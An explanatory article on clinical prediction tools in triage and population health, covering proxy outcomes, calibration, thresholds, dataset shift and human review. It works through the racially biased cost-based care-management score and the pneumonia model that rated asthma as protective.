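# Prediction tools in public health and clinical triage: past data, new settings and human review

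## How past records become a decision about a patient

Clinical prediction tools use information already on record to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease now or will suffer some event later. Some are point scores that a nurse adds up by hand, while others run inside the electronic health record and automatically produce a number for every patient. Hospitals use them to decide whom to see first and who needs a test or a closely watched bed, and public-health agencies use them to decide whom to contact, test or advise to stay at home. Developers build nearly all of these tools by gathering the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known and fitting a formula that links what staff knew at the start to what happened in the end. The hospital then applies the formula to patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

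### Triage without a prediction tool

One reason to rely on past records is that people often misjudge urgency without them. In most American emergency departments, a triage nurse uses vital signs and judgement to sort arriving patients on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I (needs life-saving treatment at once) to level V (can wait, and will need little). *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the levels that nurses assigned at 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2020 with the care patients then received. It classed 32.2% of 5.3 million adult visits as mistriaged. Nurses rated the patient's condition as more urgent than it was in 28.9% of visits (over-triage) and less urgent than it was in 3.3% (under-triage). Of the patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% in the top two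 levels. Under-triage was three times as common at some hospitals as at others, and Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of it than white patients after adjustment for other characteristics.

This standard is severe because it judges the nurse against events that nobody could foresee when the patient arrived. Version 5 of the index has since replaced the version in the study. Tests with written cases avoid the problem of hindsight, but their results are no better. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals rated 59.6% of case scenarios correctly and under-triaged 26.8%. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* measured agreement between staff who applied a version of the South African Triage Scale to identical ambulance cases. Agreement was 0.60, which the study calls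 poor, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

It is less clear how much harm under-triage causes. *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) found that patients with urgent needs whom nurses had under-triaged waited on average about 8 minutes longer for care than those rated correctly. An earlier study of 5,929 patients with three dangerous conditions, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), linked under-triage to a longer delay of 33 minutes in ordering medication for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. It found no significant delay in the first tests for one major type of heart attack, probably because departments record a heart tracing quickly whatever the triage level. So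 a prediction tool could help, though perhaps less than an error rate of one in three suggests.

### Choosing what to predict

Suppose a large city hospital decides to build its own score to identify, within minutes of arrival, patients who are about to become critically ill. (The hospital and its figures are invented.) The hospital's database doesn't record this directly, so the team has to choose a prediction target, or label, which is the recorded outcome they will train the tool to predict. They choose admission to intensive care within 24 hours, which the database records with a time stamp for every patient.

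Admission to intensive care is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, in this case how ill a patient was. It also reflects how full the hospital was and how its doctors treated people. A patient enters intensive care when a doctor asks for a bed and the unit has one. On a night when the unit was full, a very sick patient may have stayed on an ordinary ward. Another may have arrived dangerously ill but avoided intensive care because the emergency department treated them quickly. Both patients appear in the record as non-cases.

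The same difficulty arises with diseases that look better defined. A heart attack is a blockage in an artery of the heart, but a tool needs a variable to predict. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, asked whether that variable should be the level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, or a particular change in the heart tracing. The two will not identify exactly the same patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, had argued that health data are unusual because neither the outcome nor the inputs are measured perfectly, and that algorithms can reproduce or even magnify existing errors. If doctors in the invented hospital used to overlook critical illness in young adults, many sick young adults were recorded as non-cases, and a score fitted to those records will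 rate the next sick young adult as safe.

### Choosing inputs and fitting the model

The team next picks the inputs, such as age, vital signs, earlier admissions and recent blood tests. Past records hold more data on some patients than on others, because hospitals measure people when they have a reason to. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics by the physical-status class that anaesthetists assign. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. A team that keeps only patients with complete records will therefore build its tool largely on data from sick patients.

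Whether and when staff order a test can also help predict a patient's outcome. Hospital staff draw routine blood samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, and a sample taken at another hour often means that somebody was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of such patterns, describes evidence that the time of day of a laboratory order predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. A model can use this timing to make better predictions, but the timing reflects staff habits. If the hospital began to take blood from every patient on arrival, the timing would become less predictive, even with no change in the patients' biology.

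Fitting the model means finding the formula that best connects inputs to outcomes in the old records. Logistic regression, a standard method, uses

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)).

Y = 1 stands for the outcome, here admission to intensive care, and X for the inputs x₁ to xₖ. The left-hand side is the probability of the outcome given these inputs. A computer searches for the values of a and the b's that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Each b measures how strongly an input raises or lowers the risk. The constant a sets the general level, so it depends on the base rate, which is how common the outcome was among the patients in the records. Neural networks and other machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but they are also fitted to past outcomes. All these methods estimate risk under the care that earlier patients received.

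When an outcome is rare, even a very large dataset contains few cases to learn from. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) used a Swedish register in which 351 of 166,394 heart-attack patients (0.21%) had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of going home. They calculated that a model with seven inputs needed a sample of at least 33,123 patients. At that rate, the sample would include about 70 patients who had an arrest, and all of the model's information about who is at risk would have to come from them.

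### Ranking and calibration

Before using the score, the team needs to know how well it ranks patients and how well it is calibrated, two properties that are easy to confuse. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the score is well calibrated, about 20% of people given a 20% risk should have the outcome.

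A tool can rank patients well by risk and still give inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. It was developed on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. When others tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, it ranked them very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the women had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to need no major operation. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value makes a model "useful".

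The ADNEX trial was an external validation, which tests a tool on patients from a different place or period than those it was built on. Many tools have only had internal validation, on held-back or resampled records from the same source, which cannot show how well they will work elsewhere. Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 comparative studies of triage with AI or remote technology and pooled four studies of adult emergency patients, finding a good AUROC of 0.874. The review also found that calibration was poorly reported and external validation was limited, and it did not treat the AUROC as proof of better decisions or healthier patients.

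### Setting a threshold and attaching an action

A probability changes nothing until someone decides what to do about it. The team must therefore set a threshold, the score above which the tool alerts or an action follows. Statistical software will happily suggest one, for example the value that maximises the share of true cases flagged plus the share of non-cases left unflagged. That rule gives the two shares equal importance, which is almost never right in medicine, and it implicitly puts the best threshold at the base rate, however bad a missed case or a false alarm may be. Van Calster and colleagues derive the threshold from the harms instead. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true case and H the harm of acting on a non-case. For a patient with risk p, action is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H. The break-even point is the threshold t, at which

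t / (1 − t) = H / B.

If acting on a true case does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, H/B is 1/9 and the threshold t is 10%. People will differ on that ratio. When clinicians from several countries were asked about surgery for ovarian tumours, the thresholds they considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a clinician accepts 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, three for every two.

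Once a threshold is set, the tool either flags a patient or does not, and three further measures apply. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who have, or go on to have, the condition. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours (sensitivity 95%) and left 296 of the 460 with benign ones unflagged (specificity 64%). It flagged 578 women in all, so the PPV was 414/578, or 72%. Staff who receive an alert need the PPV because they know that the tool has flagged the patient, but not yet whether the patient is ill.

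A flag then triggers an action, which in the invented hospital is a bedside visit from a senior nurse within ten minutes. Each flag takes staff time, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, point out that even a technically correct recommendation can do harm if the threshold creates more work than the service can handle. The action also changes the records used to fit the next version of the tool. If the nurse's visit prevents an admission to intensive care, the flag looks like a false alarm. Conversely, a prediction can be self-fulfilling, as when a score marks a patient as beyond help, the team withholds treatment, and the patient dies as a result.

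### The same tool in another hospital

At its chosen threshold the invented score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In the city hospital, which receives many very ill patients, the base rate is 10%. A smaller district hospital, where it is 2%, now adopts the score unchanged. The formula that links these quantities is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

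The numerator is the share of all patients who are ill and flagged, and the denominator adds the share who are well and flagged. At the city hospital, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%, of flagged patients are ill. At the district hospital, the figure is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%.

| Per 1,000 patients | City hospital | District hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 16 |
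| Non-cases flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |

Using the same tool, a nurse in the city finds a critically ill patient behind almost every second alert, while a nurse in the district hospital finds one behind every seventh. This difference can be measured with net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by H/B. At a ratio of 1/9, the tool's net benefit is equivalent to about 70 true positives per 1,000 patients in the city and about 5 in the district hospital. The tool still does slightly more good than harm in the district hospital, but hardly enough to justify the nurses' time.

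It is also optimistic to assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed in a new setting. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) cites a model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein, usually of the leg) developed on patients referred to hospital. When other researchers tested it on patients in primary care, where the condition is less common, both sensitivity and specificity were lower.

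Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to build a tool and the data it is later used on. It has three basic kinds.

The mix of patients, and so the distribution of the model's inputs, P(X), can differ between the old records and the new setting. The usual example is a model built on adults and applied to children, whose normal heart rates and blood pressures are different. In the strict definition, which Elayan and colleagues use, the risk for any given set of inputs stays the same. A perfect model would therefore still be accurate in the new setting, but a real one, fitted to a limited number of patients, is least reliable for the sorts of patient that were rare in its data.

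The base rate, P(Y), can change, as it does with the thrombosis model and the invented score. If the new base rate is known, an analyst can often correct the general level of the predictions by adjusting the constant a, but Wan and colleagues note that an accurate base rate is hard to get once a tool is in clinical use.

The most troublesome change is one in the relation between signs and outcome, P(Y|X), where the same inputs come to indicate a different risk. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the course of COVID-19 from symptoms and scans on admission. As people were vaccinated and new variants spread, the same symptoms and scans no longer implied the same severity. Correcting the general level of predicted risk will not fix this. The tool may need local retraining, which means refitting it on a hospital's own past records before or during use, and that requires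 enough recent patients with known outcomes.

In practice the three overlap, so Wan and colleagues drop the condition that everything else stays fixed. Some overlap is mathematically unavoidable. The base rate is the average of P(Y|X) over all the patients who arrive, so a sicker mix of patients normally raises it. In the PPV example, the flag is itself an input. Its frequency among ill patients and among well patients stayed the same, but the base rate fell, so the probability of illness given a flag fell from 47% to 14%.

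### Naming a reviewer

The last step is to decide who checks the tool. In human review, a person examines the tool's output and can accept or reject it before it takes effect. Hospitals arrange this review in four main ways, which protect patients to very different degrees.

In the loosest arrangement, the score appears in a corner of the patient's record as advice that the nurse or doctor may ignore. If they ignore it, the score has little effect on the patient, whether or not it is accurate.

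Some alerts interrupt clinicians' work until they record a response. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, has supplied one such tool, a sepsis alert, to hundreds of hospitals. Clinicians can respond without giving the alert much thought, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that clinicians accept alerts less often as the notifications repeat. The base rate also matters here, because the district hospital's nurse has to reject six of every seven alerts and still recognise the one that is correct.

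With sign-off on a default decision, the tool's recommendation goes ahead once a person approves it. In ordinary care, the default is whatever staff would do without a prediction. Here the prediction sets the default, so disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, is likely to matter most in this arrangement. Experiments with clinicians have shown that wrong advice can reduce their accuracy.

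In an audit, someone takes a sample of past decisions, compares the predictions with what happened, and looks for groups of patients whom the tool serves badly. This is human review only in a looser sense, because the output has already affected the patients in the sample and the audit comes too late to help them. However, it is the arrangement best suited to finding dataset shift, which a clinician who sees one patient at a time can hardly notice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention that the positive predictive value of a model used nationally by the Veterans Health Administration, the American health service for former soldiers, declined over time while its false positives increased.

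For any of the first three to work, the reviewer needs the knowledge to judge the output, the time to do so and the authority to overrule it, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin stress. Even then, the reviewer can examine only the cases that reach them. When review starts with an alert, a nurse can catch the 90 false alarms per 1,000 patients in the city hospital, but there is no alert for the 20 critically ill patients whom the score missed, so only ordinary triage can find them.

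## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

The invented hospital used admission to intensive care as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. American health systems have made a similar substitution when choosing patients with complex long-term illnesses for extra help. Many rely on commercial scores that predict how much each patient will cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these scores. Developers usually keep such algorithms secret from researchers, but this team had the score's inputs, prediction target and output for every patient, and could link them to records of the patients' later health.

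### The programme and its two thresholds

Health systems use the score to fill places in "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. Ideally, a health system would choose the patients who would benefit most, but it would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Developers avoid this harder problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict needs.

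In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the software scored each patient during the programme's enrolment period, using insurance claims from the year before. The claims gave age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. Two thresholds then applied:

- Above the 97th percentile of the score, the system automatically identified the patient for enrolment.
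- Above the 55th percentile, it referred the patient to their primary-care doctor, who received information from the patient's records and claims and a prompt to consider enrolment.

For patients below the 55th percentile, the score prompted nothing.

Health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of SCAN Health Plan slides about the study, puts the figure for this product alone at 70 million a year.

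### Equal scores, unequal illness

The data came from one large academic hospital and covered primary-care patients who were insured under risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. The main comparison used about 100,000 patient-years of data (one patient-year is one person's data for one calendar year) from 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

The team tested whether Black and white patients with the same score went on to have the same outcomes on average. In symbols, the score is unbiased in this sense if

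E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. This is calibration, checked separately for each group, and the result depends entirely on which outcome takes the place of Y.

The score failed as a measure of illness because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Because a condition is only counted if a doctor diagnoses it, the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several weeks, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier research, a gap of that size implies a 30% difference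 in mortality. The programme might have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the patients it enrolled, but several checks ruled out a large effect.

Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs the following year. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who tested the tool against cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

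### How an accurate prediction of cost understates illness

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, the average difference was $1,801 a year.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's yearly costs, and that a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less. With four conditions each, the white patient costs $8,000 and the Black patient $6,200, so a tool that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the white patient higher. The Black patient would need a fifth condition, which would raise the cost to $8,200, to reach about the same score. More data or a better algorithm would not close this gap, because the tool already predicts cost correctly.

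Average spending would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Their care also involved less spending on inpatient surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

The study does not establish why spending differed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to use care even with insurance, for example through lack of transport or time off work. They also point to discrimination and mistrust of the health system among Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. A model fitted to claims can learn that certain patterns of past care precede low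 spending without data on race or an explanation of why spending differs.

### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The team ran a simulation to measure how much the disparity affected enrolment. They compared the number of chronic conditions in a white patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it. If the white patient was healthier, the Black patient took the place. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients among those the system automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

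The 46.5% is better understood as a measure of how unequal the existing selection was than as a forecast of what a better score would achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained it from a simulation that used the chronic conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when a score is calculated. The simulation also only replaced white patients with Black ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) incorrectly presents the figure as the result of changing the prediction target from cost to illness. The scores the team retrained fell far short of it.

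Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, object more generally to judging a tool by the share of places that each group receives. They argue that equalising these shares can harm every group. Their main example is a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer, with a recommended threshold of 2% for offering a screening scan. In one trial population, 62% of white people and 74% of Black people were above that threshold. If a health service screened 62% of each group, it would have to turn away Black people with risks of up to 2.6%, although they could expect to benefit. Yet Coots and colleagues accept the finding about the care-management score. The complaint there was that sicker patients lost places to healthier ones, which resulted in the low share of Black patients.

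### Changing the prediction target

The team then tested whether a different target would help. They trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same kinds of input, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. Avoidable cost is a plausible target because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, but increases spending on primary care and help at home.

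The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give that group's share of the total for each outcome among all patients in the test data.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
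| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Compared with the model trained on total cost, the model trained on chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It was worse at finding expensive patients but captured almost as much of the avoidable cost. A health system that wanted both to save money on emergencies and to reach the sickest patients would therefore have given up little by switching.

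After finishing this analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated it on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and the fitting procedure but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, but weaker evidence about how the change would affect patients, because the calculation used existing records and no program had yet used the new score to enroll anyone.

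Some health systems may have no good measure of illness to train on. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, propose a partial remedy for them, which is to keep the cost target but remove some of the inputs. Let Y be the true outcome (need), Y′ the recorded proxy (cost), X the inputs already in the model and Z one more input. Among patients with the same X, Z may rise with Y′ but fall with Y, or the other way round. If the prediction is also linear in Z, they prove that

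E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] < E[(Ŷ_X,Z − Y)²],

where Ŷ_X is the prediction of the proxy without Z and Ŷ_X,Z the prediction with it. In other words, the extra input improves the prediction of cost and worsens the prediction of need.

They tested the idea on a synthetic dataset released by the 2019 team, which imitates the statistical patterns of the real records without exposing any patient. One model predicted cost from all 150 inputs. Another used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. The second model found more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had. This contradicts the common advice to give a model all the data available.

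Changing the target has limits too, because the number of recorded chronic conditions is also a proxy. Coots and colleagues note that a model trained on diabetes diagnoses may underestimate the risk in groups that see doctors less. In the 2019 data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded as a result, a score trained on recorded conditions would still rank them too low. Methods for comparing possible targets are also limited to recorded outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes one such method, AEquity, and reports that it could identify the least biased target from a sample of only 1,024 patients.

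### What the doctors' decisions changed

The score influenced enrolment, but doctors reviewed the patients referred to them and could enrol people whom it had ranked too low, so the study also tests human review. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the observations, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. The team compared that share with the results of four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

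| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each percentile of the score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By predicted illness within each percentile | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| By highest predicted number of chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random rule shows what enrolment would have looked like if doctors had followed the score's ranking and otherwise drawn lots. Actual enrolment was less than one percentage point better for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even this may overstate the correction, since the difference was not distinguishable from chance in their own test (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than a random draw would have produced.

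The more revealing simulation kept the number of patients enrolled from each percentile the same as in reality, but chose patients within each percentile by predicted illness. This would have brought the share of Black patients to 26.9%, close to the 29.2% from dropping the cost score altogether. So the review process had plenty of room to correct the score. The doctors could also see information about each patient.

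Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had been continuously insured. The simulations could not account for such factors, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole result to the doctors' judgement. The doctors may also have had good reasons, absent from the records, to think a particular patient would not benefit. However, like dataset shift, the difference in illness between Black and white patients with the same score becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of patients.

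### Later audits

The original study covered one product at one academic centre and compared only two racial groups. The developer replicated the result nationally, so it was probably not peculiar to that hospital, but the replication covered the same product. Neither analysis measured whether patients did better after joining the programme, so the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most remains untested.

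Later researchers have mostly reused the synthetic data. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used them to test a new kind of audit. They first converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness. A separate model then grouped patients with similar values of the characteristics that predict illness. The audit compared predicted with observed illness in each group, using patients whose data had not been used to form the groups. It detected no average error across all patients, because the score underestimated illness in the sickest third of patient-years and overestimated it elsewhere, and the two errors cancelled out.

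Black patients were over-represented in that sickest third, so they suffered more from an error that affected both races. Within that third, a gap between Black and white patients also remained. Correcting the predictions for very sick patients in general would therefore remove only part of the disparity. Because the data are synthetic, this analysis adds detail to the 2019 result but cannot count as new confirmation of it.

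Other widely used scores have targets with a similar weakness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) assessed four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. All four predict use of hospital care, which depends on insurance, local hospitals and a patient's willingness to seek help, as well as on need.

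Standard bias checks treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so they cannot detect a fault in that outcome. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applied common readmission models to 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. In Maryland, a points score called LACE predicted readmission after 18.6% of Black patients' discharges and 12.9% of white patients', while the actual rates of unplanned readmission were 12.8% and 11.1%. Across the models, false alarms were more common among Black patients and missed cases more common among white patients. This does not necessarily mean that the models give Black patients more help than they need, because a patient who needed to return to hospital but never got there counts as a non-case. The study warns that such error rates may reflect gaps in care.

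### Whether health systems still use cost-trained scores

In 2019, predicting cost was normal practice. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the society, eight of the largest health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the findings. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not break any regulator's rules, though US non-discrimination rules now cover decision tools of this kind.

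Cost prediction is still used to set payments. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes how Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, predicts each person's costs from age, sex and diagnoses to decide how much to pay private health plans. Cost is a sensible target there because the payment is meant to cover what a plan will spend. The same prediction would again be a poor proxy if a health system used it to decide who needs a nurse.

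It is much less clear how many health systems still choose patients for care management this way. Coots and colleagues call it "a common strategy", but they cite the 2019 study for this. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the developer would build better health measures into a later version of its product. They never named the product, so it is difficult for outsiders to find out whether the developer did this.

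## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The care-management score went wrong because cost is a poor substitute for illness. Hospitals record deaths reliably, so a model can be trained to predict death directly. Such a model can still be dangerous, because whether a patient dies depends partly on how doctors treat them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes and re-analyses the best-known example, a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s.

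### A rule that was true of the records

The project aimed to cut costs by admitting fewer pneumonia patients to hospital. A model would estimate each patient's probability of death before anyone decided on admission. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. Home is also safer for many low-risk patients, especially those with weakened immune systems.

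The researchers compared several ways of building the model. Neural networks ranked patients best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The rating matched the records, even though pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma. Hospitals had usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than of pneumonia patients in general. The model linked asthma to survival without accounting for the intensive care. Used for triage, it would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive.

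Testing the model on patients from other hospitals might not have exposed the problem. If those hospitals also sent people with asthma to intensive care, the rule would have been accurate there too.

Caruana and colleagues present intensive care as the established reason for the pattern, but *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls it only likely. People with asthma may also have sought help sooner, an explanation Caruana and colleagues consider for other lung diseases. Patients sent home would still keep part of any benefit from arriving early, so nobody knows exactly how many deaths the rule would have caused.

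### Reading the model before using it

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and knew they could remove it by dropping the asthma input or retraining the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they had no way to find other patterns of the same kind. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and appeared to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. Asthma also had a negative weight in that model, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

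In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They used a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age or temperature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The computer finds these curves and heat maps from the data, and a doctor can look at them one at a time. For instance, a body temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise a 10% risk to at least about 23%.

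On these data, doctors did not have to give up accuracy to get a model they could understand. The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to interpret. A 2017 AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the new model as being as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

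The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

An expert can repair such a model by setting a curve to zero or redrawing it. However, it is hard to tell from the records how far to raise the risk for asthma, because they contain few or no comparable patients who stayed at home. Deleting the asthma input and retraining might not be enough either. Removing an input changes the curves of the inputs correlated with it, so some of the misleading reduction in risk might shift to wheezing, which was also in the data.

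This kind of human review happens before the tool scores any patients. Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that an expert must be able to understand and edit a healthcare model before use, even if its AUROC on test data is 0.95. Such review gives some protection, but reviewers notice only what seems odd to them. The protective rating for asthma stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows. The same model also showed a jump in risk at about age 86. Few reviewers would question this, because they expect very old people to have a higher risk of death, but the jump may be an artefact or may mean that doctors treated patients over 85 differently.

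A model's size can also limit expert review. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same type, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict hospital readmission. They acknowledge that experts cannot carefully examine that many terms, and suggest sorting them by importance.

### Risk under current care

Van Geloven and colleagues describe the asthma mistake in more general terms. A model fitted to ordinary records, without regard to treatment, estimates what they call risk under current care. For a treatment T, which a patient either received (1) or did not (0), this risk is

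P(Y = 1 | X) = P(T = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1) + P(T = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0).

The model's predicted risk is an average of the outcomes of treated and untreated patients, weighted by how often doctors treated similar patients. For pneumonia patients with asthma, nearly all the weight fell on those in intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs a different quantity, P(Y₀ = 1 | X), where Y₀ is the outcome the patient would have without hospital treatment.

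British general practitioners face a milder version of the problem with QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and helps them decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started statins during those ten years. A person may therefore have a low score because similar people went on to take statins, and a doctor may then decide not to prescribe them because of that score.

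Misreading a model can also affect public-health policy. An early analysis of primary-care records from more than 17 million British adults found that smokers had a lower rate of death from COVID-19 than non-smokers, after adjustment for other factors, including respiratory disease. Because smoking causes respiratory disease, this adjustment probably hid part of the harm. The analysts warned against interpreting the association as causal. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers still took smoking to be protective at first, and France nearly excluded smokers from its shielding policy.

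### A harmful policy with a better AUROC

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a tool can lead doctors to withhold treatment that patients need without becoming less accurate, so the harm may go unnoticed.

They consider two groups of patients, X = 0 and X = 1, and one treatment. The historical policy, π₀, was the same for everyone: doctors treated all patients or none. A model f then predicts the probability of an outcome in each group, and the hospital treats only the patients whose prediction exceeds a threshold λ. The new policy is

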